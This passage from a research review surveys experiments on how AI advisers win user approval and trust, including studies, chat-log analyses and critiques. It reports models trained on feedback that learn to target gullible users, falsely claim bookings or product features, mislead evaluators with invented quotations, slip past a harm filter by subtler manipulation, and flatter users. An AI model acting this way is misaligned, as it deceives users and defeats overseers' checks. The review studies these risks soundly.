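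Williams and colleagues acknowledge that risky actions would not realistically lead to higher ratings so reliably. They argue that a model might still learn to recognise the users most likely to enjoy such an action and encourage only them. Their evidence that models can single people out like this comes from the therapy setting.

### Singling out the users who are easily led

Most people seeking help with a harmful habit would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging it, so Williams and colleagues trained a model on a mix of simulated users. Some had profiles describing them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and gave high ratings when it told them what they wanted to hear. The rest were described as independent and rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were in the first group, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while advising the others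 properly.

In follow-up tests with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the model learned to target gullible users even without a description of them as gullible. When favourite colour was the only difference between the profiles, it learned to target the users who liked red. When the opening messages were identical, it could distinguish the two kinds of user only from the rest of the conversation. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gullible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

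Such behaviour is hard to find by looking at averages when a model misbehaves with only 2% of users. The model trained with users of whom 2% were easily led scored the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

The researchers tried to prevent the harm by having another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced bad behaviour, but the booking assistant switched to subtler manipulation that the filter often missed. It stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and began discouraging people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The researchers also mixed in standard safety examples, which made up as much as three-quarters of the training data. This did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores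 on the standard tests and so could have made the model look safer than it was.

### Winning customers, voters and followers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to compete for an audience's preference. Llama and Qwen models with about 8 billion parameters wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions from the same product description, candidate biography or news article. Twenty simulated people with different personalities commented on the versions and each chose one. Training made the model more likely to write like the version most of these people chose, and one variant of the training also taught it to predict their comments.

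That variant produced these results on new material. A win rate of 50% would mean that the audience liked the trained and untrained models equally.

| Model and task | Trained model's win rate | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
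| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

The misleading messages either misrepresented a product or contained disinformation, according to another language model that compared them with the original material. They generally became more common even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. One of Qwen's social media posts gave a higher number of deaths than the article it was based on.

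Most of the absolute changes are small, and the link between deception and success is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Llama's 6.3% gain in sales and 14% rise in deceptive marketing, which the summary reports together, came from two different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain increased misrepresentation by 5.7%. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in sales, while Llama's social media posts became more popular and less misleading. Training for popularity often increased deception in these tests, but the messages' popularity did not always come from deception.

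El and Zou also showed real people pairs of Llama's product descriptions. The participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to its win rate with the simulated audience. They were choosing between single messages from a seller they would not meet again, so they could not punish it for a misleading pitch.

False claims increased far more in the 2026 experiment that rewarded Qwen models for changing a stubborn listener's beliefs. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* notes that some of those claims may be mistakes rather than deception, but the difference hardly matters to a user deciding whether to follow the advice.

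### Penalising false beliefs

A seller can mislead a buyer without saying anything false, by talking about a house's large garden and never mentioning that it has no garage. To capture this, *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measured deception by its effect on the listener. The researchers compared the listener's beliefs with the facts before and after a conversation, then divided the increase in error by the number of things the speaker said. In 60 conversations that people also rated for deceptiveness, this measure correlated with the human ratings at 0.79, higher than any of the four alternatives.

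The researchers then tested eight models in four tasks, including selling a house and giving nutrition advice. They reported deception in about 26% of the models' turns even without an instruction to deceive. Training to follow instructions, which often uses human ratings, had mixed effects. On a scale from 0 to 1, the smaller Llama 3.1 model's deception score fell from 0.44 to 0.13 in the nutrition task, while the larger model's score rose from 0.20 to 0.67 in the house task. The comparisons can't isolate the effect of training on approval because the finished models differ in several ways.

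Abdulhai and colleagues also trained a small Llama model on whole conversations about a house, with different rewards.

| Version of the model | Success at the task | Deception score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction-tuned model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Trained to succeed at the task | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Trained to imitate selected conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Trained to reduce deception | 0.40 | 0.11 |

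Training against deception cut the deception score by 77.6% compared with the standard model. It also lowered average success by about a quarter, although the paper reports no significant sacrifice in performance. Imitating selected conversations halved deception with almost no loss of success, so a company may prefer that method.

Training the model to succeed made it neither more deceptive nor more successful, so the result can't show what effective sales training would do. The penalty for deception also required a complete list of the relevant facts about the house. Developers have no comparable list for most questions people ask an adviser.

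### Approval from people who cannot check

When people can't tell whether an answer is right, training on their approval may reward answers that only look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with questions about long stories and with programming problems. They trained small models on automatic scores meant to stand in for human judgement. Thirty-five people then had three minutes to evaluate each answer about a story, and ten students had ten minutes to evaluate each program. Both groups earned more for correct evaluations.

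| | Stories, general score | Stories, task-specific score | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% to 48.2% | 42.9% to 58.5% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 46.7% to 70.2% | 41.0% to 65.1% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' answers were barely more accurate after training. Their arguments for wrong answers became more consistent, sometimes with invented quotations or statistics that evaluators found convincing. Their faulty programs became harder to read, and more of them passed the simple tests that evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent at least as long checking the trained models' work, so laziness does not explain their extra mistakes.

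Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the training. The software had cut the stories so short that in about 87% of cases the model didn't have enough information to answer the question. The system that scored its answers had no access to the story at all, so it could reward only arguments that sounded right. Under these conditions, the model could hardly learn to answer correctly. The critics still accept that training on user feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Carroll also co-led the study with simulated users.

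When they supplied the full stories, used a newer model and prompted it to reason step by step, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They tested only one of the two scoring systems for stories and did not repeat the human evaluations. Their result still suggests that Wen and colleagues' figures overstate how much models from a well-run training process mislead people, because a model that can earn approval with correct answers gains less from misleading ones.

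Like the faulty scoring system, a user asking about a pension may be able to judge only how convincing an answer sounds. The adviser usually has more information than Wen's model did, so it could give a good answer. But if the user would approve of a bad answer just as readily, the prospect of approval gives the adviser no extra reason to give a good one.

### Rating advice after seeing the result

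One remedy is to ask for ratings later, when users know how things turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea with an assistant that helps simulated customers choose between three products. The assistant can see each product's features, but the customer has to ask about them. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys a product without the feature they need scores −1. Otherwise the score is the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. A customer who pays £1,000 for a television when the cheapest suitable one costs £800 scores 0.8.

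In one version, customers rated the assistant as soon as the conversation ended. As training went on, their ratings rose while their actual scores fell below zero, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing. When a customer asked for a television with 8K resolution and none of the three had it, the trained assistant claimed that two did.

In the other version, customers gave their ratings after seeing a separate language model's simulation of what happened after the purchase. Their ratings and scores both rose, and the assistant told them that none of the televisions had 8K resolution. The same method improved results for restaurant recommendations and advice on choosing courses. In a study with real people, participants also made better choices with the assistant trained this way and were more satisfied with it.

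The method works because the assistant can't change the simulated result by making the product sound better. A false promise may still persuade a customer to buy, but it no longer earns a good rating once the customer learns the truth. The reward therefore matches the customer's outcome more closely, and a customer who gets honest advice and buys nothing is better off than one who buys the wrong television.

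The delay exists only inside the simulation. Real customers may forget what the assistant told them, or blame the shop for a bad purchase. The experiment shows the value of seeing a result before rating the advice, but not how well people would rate advice after waiting months for the result.

### Testing whether trust builds over months

Nearly all these experiments measured a response to one message or one short conversation. Williams and colleagues used conversations of one or two turns in their four settings. They also tried training over up to ten turns, but it was too unstable to produce much more harmful behaviour than the shorter version. Cursor and Meta may serve the same people for months, but the rewards they describe come from individual reactions, and neither company reported how users' trust or checking changed over time. The evidence therefore shows that models can learn to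 exploit immediate approval, but not that they learn to give up approval now to gain a more dependent user later, as the adviser in Oberman's model does.

An experiment could test for that sacrifice directly. Every week for six months, several hundred volunteers might use an assistant for low-stakes tasks whose answers researchers can check. One unchanging model would supply the recommendations. A second model would control only how they are presented, including how confident they sound and whether users are shown how to check the answer. Any growth in reliance could then not come from better recommendations.

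Researchers would train the second model in three ways, using its rating for each reply, its total ratings over the six months, or the users' results. They would record how often people followed the advice, how often they checked it and how well they did without it. If the model trained on total ratings learned to build dependence, some of its early replies would lower its immediate ratings but make people rely on it more later. Training on each reply's rating should eliminate such replies. Near the end, the researchers could make the recommendations less accurate for some volunteers and see whether those volunteers relied on the advice less.

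Training would need far more six-month relationships than researchers could arrange with people, so most of the users would have to be simulated. The simulation would need a realistic model of how trust changes, perhaps fitted to volunteers' behaviour, as Chen and colleagues fitted their robot's model. A single total for six months also gives little indication of which replies earned it. If no dependence-building appeared, the training method might have been too weak to find it. Researchers should therefore first check that the method can find a harmless strategy whose reward comes equally late.

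## Experiments on when users trust an AI adviser

An AI adviser can gain from being trusted more without giving better advice, but how much it gains depends on its users. Researchers have tested how well people notice that an AI adviser is unreliable, and what increases their trust in one when its advice is no better.

### Measuring reliance on advice

Psychologists usually study advice with the Judge-Advisor method. A participant, called the judge, answers a question alone, hears an adviser's view and then gives a final answer. Researchers measure reliance by how much the answer changes. Someone who guesses that a bridge is 100 metres long, hears "200" and settles on 150 has moved halfway to the adviser's answer. When there are only two possible answers, researchers count how often the judge switches to the adviser's. They need the first answer because a judge who already agreed with the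 adviser might have given the same final answer without any advice.

Most of this research used human advisers who gave a number or picked an option. Jones and colleagues extended the method to conversations with a chatbot. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it were shrunk to the same size. They rated their confidence in each answer, then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered those five again.

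In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and to be as persuasive as it could, even when that answer was false. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. It agreed with the participant's first answer in two of these and disagreed in two. In the fifth, it always disagreed, and the main measure was how many participants switched to its answer.

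### With and without the correct answers

Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did. The table gives the share who switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question.

| Experiment | Participant's view of the fifth question | Saw correct answers | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
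| 2 | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Confident and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | Confident and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |

People who saw the correct answers relied much less on an adviser that had been wrong, while people who didn't see them relied on good and bad advisers about equally. The gap between 38% and 48% in the last row could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that people preferred the bad adviser.

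The 123 students in the first experiment and the 128 in the second discussed a question they had been very unsure about, and about 40% would have switched answers by chance. The third experiment, with 420 students, was a harder test of persuasion. Its fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, so the adviser always had to argue for a false answer. It also randomly assigned participants to see the correct answers or not, so differences between these groups could not be explained by recruiting different kinds of people, as they could between the first two experiments.

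Feedback did not protect people from an adviser that gave good advice at first and bad advice later. Participants who had seen it get four questions right gave up a correct answer on its advice 67% of the time, compared with 38% for those who had heard the same advice but never learned that it was right. In Sobel's model, an enemy tells the truth early to gain this advantage later.

Some participants in the third experiment got a one-line hint from the AI instead of a conversation. Overall, conversations persuaded 42% of people and hints persuaded 17%. With feedback, a good record also helped the hints, raising their success from 6% to 25%. People may therefore learn whether an AI is reliable much as they learn whether any other signal is, while a conversation adds persuasive force.

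### Noticing errors without doubting the adviser

Participants who got no feedback noticed some errors. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, they switched to the adviser's answer 81% of the time when it was true and 48% when it was false. Yet people who had resisted false answers were no more sceptical of the adviser on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that they felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

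People resisted false answers better when they had been more confident at the start. Across all four experiments, true answers were only about one percentage point more persuasive than false ones for people who had been 50% confident, but about 17 points more persuasive for people who had been 90% confident. Confidence is an unreliable defence, though, because 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a subject were no harder to persuade than others, but people who liked to think hard about things were somewhat harder to persuade.

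Participants also struggled to tell why an adviser was wrong. After the first experiment, those whose adviser had always been wrong rated honest error and deliberate deception about equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale. The adviser had been instructed to mislead them. Someone who mistakes a shopping assistant's deception about physics for incompetence might stop asking it about physics but still trust its advice on what to buy.

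Pescetelli and Yeung found in 2021 that people could tell good human advisers from bad ones without feedback, by placing more trust in those who confidently agreed with them. This can work well when the adviser's errors are independent of the user's. For example, if a user is right on 70% of two-choice questions, an adviser who is right on 80% will agree with the user on 62% of them (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2), while an adviser who is right on half will agree on only 50%.

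Users cannot judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them if they are only guessing, because every independent adviser will then agree with them half the time. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants had similarly been wrong about half of the first four questions, and the adviser disagreed with them on half, so they could not use agreement to tell which advisers were good. People may judge advisers better on subjects they know well.

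An adviser that hears users' opinions first can also exploit those who judge advisers by how often they agree. If it repeats the user's opinion on every question, it will be right only 70% of the time, as the user is, but it will look better to that user than an adviser that is right 80% of the time.

### AI and human advisers compared

In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone saw the correct answers. Participants ended up with the adviser's answer in 83% of conversations with the AI and 65% of those with a person.

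That gap exists partly because the AI was better at arguing. The human advisers had to defend an assigned answer whether or not they believed it, and nearly half the time it contradicted their own first answer. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when they defended the true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. One adviser told a participant that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. The researchers did not tell participants who or what was advising them, although 94% of those who talked to the AI guessed correctly. The experiment therefore cannot show how much people would trust an AI over a person who gave identical advice.

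A good record helped the AI much more than it helped human advisers. On the fifth question, the AI persuaded 90% of participants if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. People may expect a machine to be more consistent than a person. The human advisers may also have made their good records less persuasive by explaining correct answers badly.

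The AI persuaded 83% of participants the first time it disagreed with them, before it had any track record. After four correct answers it persuaded 90%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and falls when users see errors, rather than building up through good advice.

That conclusion is less certain because the AI defended a true answer more often in those first conversations than in the last ones, and true answers were easier to defend. When the researchers allowed for this, a perfect record raised the AI's success from 74% to 90% in one analysis, although the rise was only borderline significant in another. Still, an adviser that people already trust has limited room to gain more trust, so it may benefit more from hiding its errors. In Yu and colleagues' card game, a robot rewarded for trust gave more of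 its false advice in cases where the player could not discover it.

Participants earned nothing for correct answers in any of the four experiments, and they had all five conversations in one sitting. People may be more careful with advice about their own money or health, and may learn more about an assistant they use for months.

### Following advice on personal problems

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, had 2,302 UK residents talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their own problems with health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had asked for personal advice reported following it. In the control group, 59.5% reported following whatever advice had come up.

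People did not follow advice less when more was at stake. They reported following more than 60% of the advice that an AI grader rated as high-stakes, meaning it was consequential, time-consuming or hard to reverse. Among people with very severe problems, 62% followed the advice. Luettgau and colleagues see this as a sign that users don't adjust their reliance to the possible consequences.

High reliance is not necessarily overreliance, however. Only 0.09% of the model's messages were potentially harmful, and a filter that professionals had helped the researchers build stopped these from reaching participants. Participants also reported their own behaviour, so they may have misremembered it or said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

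The trial also tested what makes people more likely to follow advice. Instructing the model to give more actionable advice or to follow safe professional practice made no reliable difference. Giving it personal information, such as the participant's age and answers to questionnaires, raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The effect is small, but an assistant that remembers hundreds of conversations has far more information about its user than this model had.

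Personal information may have raised reliance by making the advice more useful. In support of this, people who received personalised advice reported slightly better well-being at the follow-up than those who received general advice. But neither kind of advice gave a lasting benefit over a casual chat about hobbies, and people felt slightly worse immediately after receiving advice. An assistant judged by how often users follow its advice would still have looked successful in this trial.

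### Agreeing with the user

If users take agreement as a sign of good judgement, an adviser can win their trust by taking their side. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 language models do this. They report that the rate at which the models affirmed users' actions was 49 percentage points higher than the rate for people, though they word it as 49% more often, which sounds like a relative increase.

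On everyday requests for advice, people endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 39% of the time, while AI models did so about 87% of the time on average. The difference is 48 percentage points; a relative increase of 48% would have put the models at only 58%. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of posts from a Reddit forum whose members had agreed that the writer was in the wrong. The human rate there is zero by definition, so a relative increase can't be calculated. On statements about harmful or dishonest acts, the models' endorsement rate was 47%. The average of 48, 51 and 47 is about 49. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* also gives the chart's results for everyday requests in percentage points, with individual models 38 to 55 points above people.

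Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people to see how endorsement affects users. In the most realistic one, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their lives with an AI. The researchers had set up the AI either to endorse what the participant had done or to disapprove of it. The table shows how the two groups' ratings differed on a seven-point scale.

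| Participant's rating | Difference with the endorsing AI |
|---|---|
| Belief that they had been in the right | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 |
| Quality of the AI's responses | +0.46 |
| Trust in the AI's ability | +0.43 |
| Trust in the AI's integrity | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.61 |

Trust ratings were about 6% to 9% higher for the AI that made people less willing to apologise, and the likelihood of returning to it was about 13% higher. These effects are modest, but they came from a single conversation. Participants often described this AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In another experiment, endorsement swayed people more if they saw the adviser as objective.

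Nobody can say for certain who was in the right in a real conflict, so the endorsing AI may sometimes have given the better answer. The other two experiments avoided this problem by using hypothetical conflicts based on Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Endorsement also raised trust in those experiments. None of the experiments included a neutral adviser, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from participants losing trust in an AI that criticised them. Either way, an adviser rewarded for approval would have the same reason to side with the user.

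Open praise is also associated with persuasion. When Jones and colleagues held the AI's other strategies constant, the odds that participants would adopt its answer were 1.8 times as high in conversations where it flattered them. To reduce the chance that the AI was flattering people because they had already started to agree, the researchers looked only at its opening message, and the odds were then 2.5 times as high. They did not assign flattery at random, so they could not establish that it caused the persuasion. GPT-5 persuaded most people even though it flattered them in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions, so flattery was not essential.

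In the AI Security Institute trial, overall sycophancy was unrelated to whether people followed the advice. But in an exploratory analysis of the components of sycophancy, people followed advice more often when the model had flattered them or sought their validation.

The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes research in which participants found a complimentary chatbot less genuine. When it stopped complimenting them but still shifted its opinions towards theirs, they were much less likely to notice, and many found it more authentic. Developers who remove only the flattery that users complain about may leave behind a kind of agreement that users find more convincing.

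### Cues that track accuracy and cues that do not

People judge an adviser by many other features of its answers. Some of these features would change if the advice got worse, so they can help users decide when to rely on it, but others would stay the same.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed studies of people using AI tools that sometimes gave false information. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers contained noticeable inconsistencies or cited sources, which make an answer easier to check. Explanations could make people rely more on both right and wrong answers and ask fewer follow-up questions, perhaps because an explanation makes an answer feel complete without making it easier to check.

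A standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Such a notice appears beside every answer, so it cannot help users tell which ones are wrong. Descriptions of where a particular AI tends to fail were more useful, and helped people catch errors in three kinds of task.

An adviser's stated confidence can help or mislead users, depending on how well it matches the adviser's accuracy. Blanchard and colleagues cite research in which explanations that matched a language model's internal confidence narrowed the gap between how sure users were and how often the model was right. This worked because users responded to how confident the explanations sounded. The same response would benefit an adviser that overstated its confidence, as the strategic agent did in the Confidence Game.

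Users may also treat length as a reason to trust an answer, and AI advisers write much more than people do. A long explanation can be thorough or just padded. These experiments offer only weak evidence that length alone persuades people. In the AI Security Institute trial, the model's messages averaged about the same length for people who followed its advice as for those who did not. Jones and colleagues found little connection between the number of messages in a conversation and the adviser's success. However, neither study varied length at random or measured whether longer answers made people feel more certain.

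Giving an automated adviser a human name can increase trust in it without making it more accurate. *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted* (Dolan, 2026) describes experiments by Erik Hermann and Max Alberhasky in which people imagined investing money. They were more willing to take advice from their romantic partner than from an automated financial adviser, but when the researchers called the adviser "Alex", people accepted its advice as readily as their partner's. The name worked mainly by increasing emotional trust, the feeling that the adviser cared about them, and less by making it seem competent. The decisions were hypothetical, and a name may influence people less when their own savings are at risk.

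In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026), 1,256 people used a financial decision aid. A more human-like design increased their trust in the aid, which in turn made them see less risk. This indirect effect appeared among people who knew little about finance, who are also likely to find the advice hardest to check.

Cheng and colleagues found much less effect when they varied how warm and human their AI sounded. The warmer style had no significant overall effect on trust and did not change how strongly endorsement influenced people's judgement. Making an AI seem human may matter more in finance, where people start out wary of machines, than in a conversation about a family argument. The experiments also differed in that one tested a name and the other a tone of voice.

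In nearly all these experiments, the researchers chose the cue, such as by instructing the AI to endorse people or giving it a name, and then measured the effect. The results show that an adviser could gain trust in these ways, but not that any AI system has learned to do so for that purpose. The evidence on agreement comes closest to showing this, because the 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested endorsed users without being instructed to be sycophantic. But training on approval of single replies would be enough to produce that behaviour. A model cultivating trust might agree more with new or sceptical users and less once they relied on it, but none of these experiments tested for that pattern. Records of real conversations can show how often assistants behave in these ways, but usually not why.

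### When trust does not change decisions

An adviser can also win trust without gaining any influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The researchers told them truthfully which kind of adviser they would have.

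| | AI adviser | Human adviser | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers who endorsed the participant's plan | 87% | 47% | – |
| Average amount the adviser suggested | £36.70 | £35.90 | – |
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |

People rated the AI 0.92 standard deviations more trustworthy than the human advisers, and also more convincing and rational. The more an adviser seemed to agree with them, the less manipulative they thought it was. Yet the differences in donations were small enough to be due to chance. With about 150 people in each group, the experiment could have missed an effect of a few pounds.

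The extra trust made so little difference partly because the AI and human advisers, when they suggested a figure, suggested almost the same one. People who trusted the AI more therefore had no reason to donate a different amount. The AI seems to have reached its figure by accommodating the participants. When the researchers asked the same model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. An adviser that wins trust by agreeing gives up influence over the current decision, so it gains only if it can use that trust later. This experiment ended after one decision.

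Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted an AI adviser less than a supposed human one but were still swayed by it. In one of their experiments, participants read identical AI-written replies, but the researchers told some of them that a person had written the reply. Those participants trusted the source more, by about half a point for ability and a full point for integrity on a seven-point scale, but the supposed human's endorsement influenced their judgement no more than the AI's did. A user's low opinion of AI advice may therefore not offer much protection against its influence.

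Users do not always prefer an adviser that agrees with them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers. One dilemma was whether to take a promotion or keep more time for the children. For someone who put family first, one adviser would recommend keeping the family time for the children's sake. Another would recommend the same choice because it left the person free for a bigger job later. A third would recommend the promotion because the money would help the family.

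In 40% of choices, participants picked the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision. They picked the one that matched their values and their decision in 31%, and the one that matched only their decision in 29%. People who see several replies side by side may welcome a reasoned alternative more than people who have just heard criticism from their only adviser. The researchers inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire instead of asking, so some participants may have agreed with the supposedly opposite recommendation.

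A shared value is still poor evidence of good advice. In every dilemma, the researchers were able to use the same value to argue for either decision. A company's assistant could similarly recommend the company's more expensive pension plan to one customer for the sake of their family and to another for the sake of their independence.

Participants were more cautious about giving the advisers more power. When choosing an adviser for new tasks, they rejected all three 12% of the time for a consultation, 27% for drafting a message they could edit and 38% for acting on their behalf. The consultations and the actions involved the same six situations, including screening job applicants and replying to an apology, so the difference between 12% and 38% reflects how much control people would be giving up. People who like consulting an adviser may therefore still need persuading before they let it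 act alone.

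## What records of deployed assistants show

Chat logs from real assistants show how often people hand over personal decisions to an AI, and how they rate the result.

### Deference in Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, they had language models read the conversations. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest on several four-level scales from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, a loose standard that counts a "mild" case rated "moderate" as a match.

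Two of the scales measure how users treat the assistant. Authority projection means treating it as an authority whose guidance is superior or definitive. Reliance and dependency means coming to need its help to function well in daily life.

| Level | Authority projection | Reliance and dependency |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Treats the AI as the expert on some subjects | Checks with it habitually but copes without it |
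| Moderate | Regularly puts its judgement above their own | Has difficulty functioning without it |
| Severe | Submits to it completely | Cannot get through the day without it |

Sharma and colleagues do not treat dependency or authority projection as harmful in itself, since people sensibly regard doctors as authorities. Severe cases of each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations but fewer than about one in 300, which was the rate for users in severe distress. Counting moderate and severe cases together, the researchers described 3,850 conversations showing dependency and 539 showing authority projection. If those are all the cases in the sample, the rates are about one conversation in 390 and one in 2,800, respectively. Some of the 539 were errors because the classifier mixed up the roles when users had told the assistant to call them "Master".

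In the severe dependency cases, people asked the assistant what to do before almost every action, such as whether to shower or eat first. About a quarter of those with moderate or severe dependency seemed to have no working support from other people. But the study looked at each conversation separately, so it could not show whether anyone's dependence had grown, or how many people were dependent.

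The study also rated the risk that a conversation might distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or take over decisions that depend on their values. The most common severe risk was distorted beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

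Users usually asked for this kind of help. Nearly all users who let the assistant make moral judgements for them had asked it for a verdict, and they rarely objected to its answer. Signs of harm were rarer than signs of risk. In 0.018% of conversations, users had acted on the assistant's advice in ways that seemed to conflict with their own values, such as sending a message it had written and then regretting it. The true rate is probably higher, because people who regret a message may not return to tell the assistant.

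### A rising trend in the feedback data

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues measured the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate or severe risks became more common, as did dependency and the other warning signs. The increase was sharpest around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued for months, so the new models probably don't fully explain it. Risks also rose within the most affected topics, so a shift towards personal topics cannot fully explain the increase either.

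Part of the rise could come from changes in who leaves ratings. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 rated conversations show dependency and 600 are complaints about basic mistakes. If a better model halves the complaints and nothing else changes, the dependency rate rises from 2% to 2.9% (20 of 700), although nobody has become more dependent.

### How users rated risky conversations

Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values or adopted moral judgements that were not their own, probably because users expressed regret in many of these conversations. People seem to rate an assistant lower for harm they notice, but those who still hold a false belief think they got good advice.

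If developers train a model on these ratings, they will therefore reward some advice that users have not yet recognised as bad. Liang and colleagues' simulated shoppers avoided this problem by rating the advice after seeing the result.

The ratings are limited evidence because each applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious reply. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to a ready-made text message may just think it is well written. The comparison also covers only the three risks, not dependency or authority projection.

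Sharma and colleagues tested whether the problem carries over into training with a preference model, which predicts which answers people prefer and supplies a reward for training. They used one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They generated 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts and scored them with the preference model. Selecting the highest-scoring answers made little difference to the share that took judgement away from the user. This preference model therefore neither encouraged such answers, as raw ratings might, nor discouraged them.

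### Asking for a verdict

Myra Cheng, who led the experiments on AI that endorses users in conflicts, has also studied how people phrase personal questions. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) distinguish asking an AI for a judgement or decision, which they call using it as an oracle, from asking for help in reaching one. They apply the distinction to four tasks, shown here with invented examples.

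| Task | Using the AI as an oracle | Asking for help to think |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding people | "Is she angry with me?" | "What else could her message mean?" |
| Judging right and wrong | "Was I unfair to him?" | "How might each of us see this?" |
| Choosing what to do | "Should I take the job?" | "What are my options?" |
| Expressing oneself | "Write my apology." | "Make my draft apology shorter." |

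A language model sorted about 68,000 public prompts into these categories. Most came from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and the rest from ThoughtTrace, a smaller set gathered in 2026. People asked for a verdict in more than 90% of their requests about other people's motives or about right and wrong, and in about half of their requests when they were choosing what to do or writing to someone.

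Another 52 people donated their own chat histories, a total of 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026. The odds that a given person asked for a verdict in a personal question rose by about 40% a year. Someone who asked for one in half of their personal questions would do so in about 58% of them a year later. People also sent about twice as many messages each year as the year before, so the number of these requests grew even faster.

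As a share of all messages, however, requests for verdicts did not clearly increase, partly because people less often asked the AI to write personal messages for them. WildChat showed no significant overall change between April 2023 and May 2024. The donors were also an unusual group, since all already used AI for personal matters and most people invited to donate did not finish the study.

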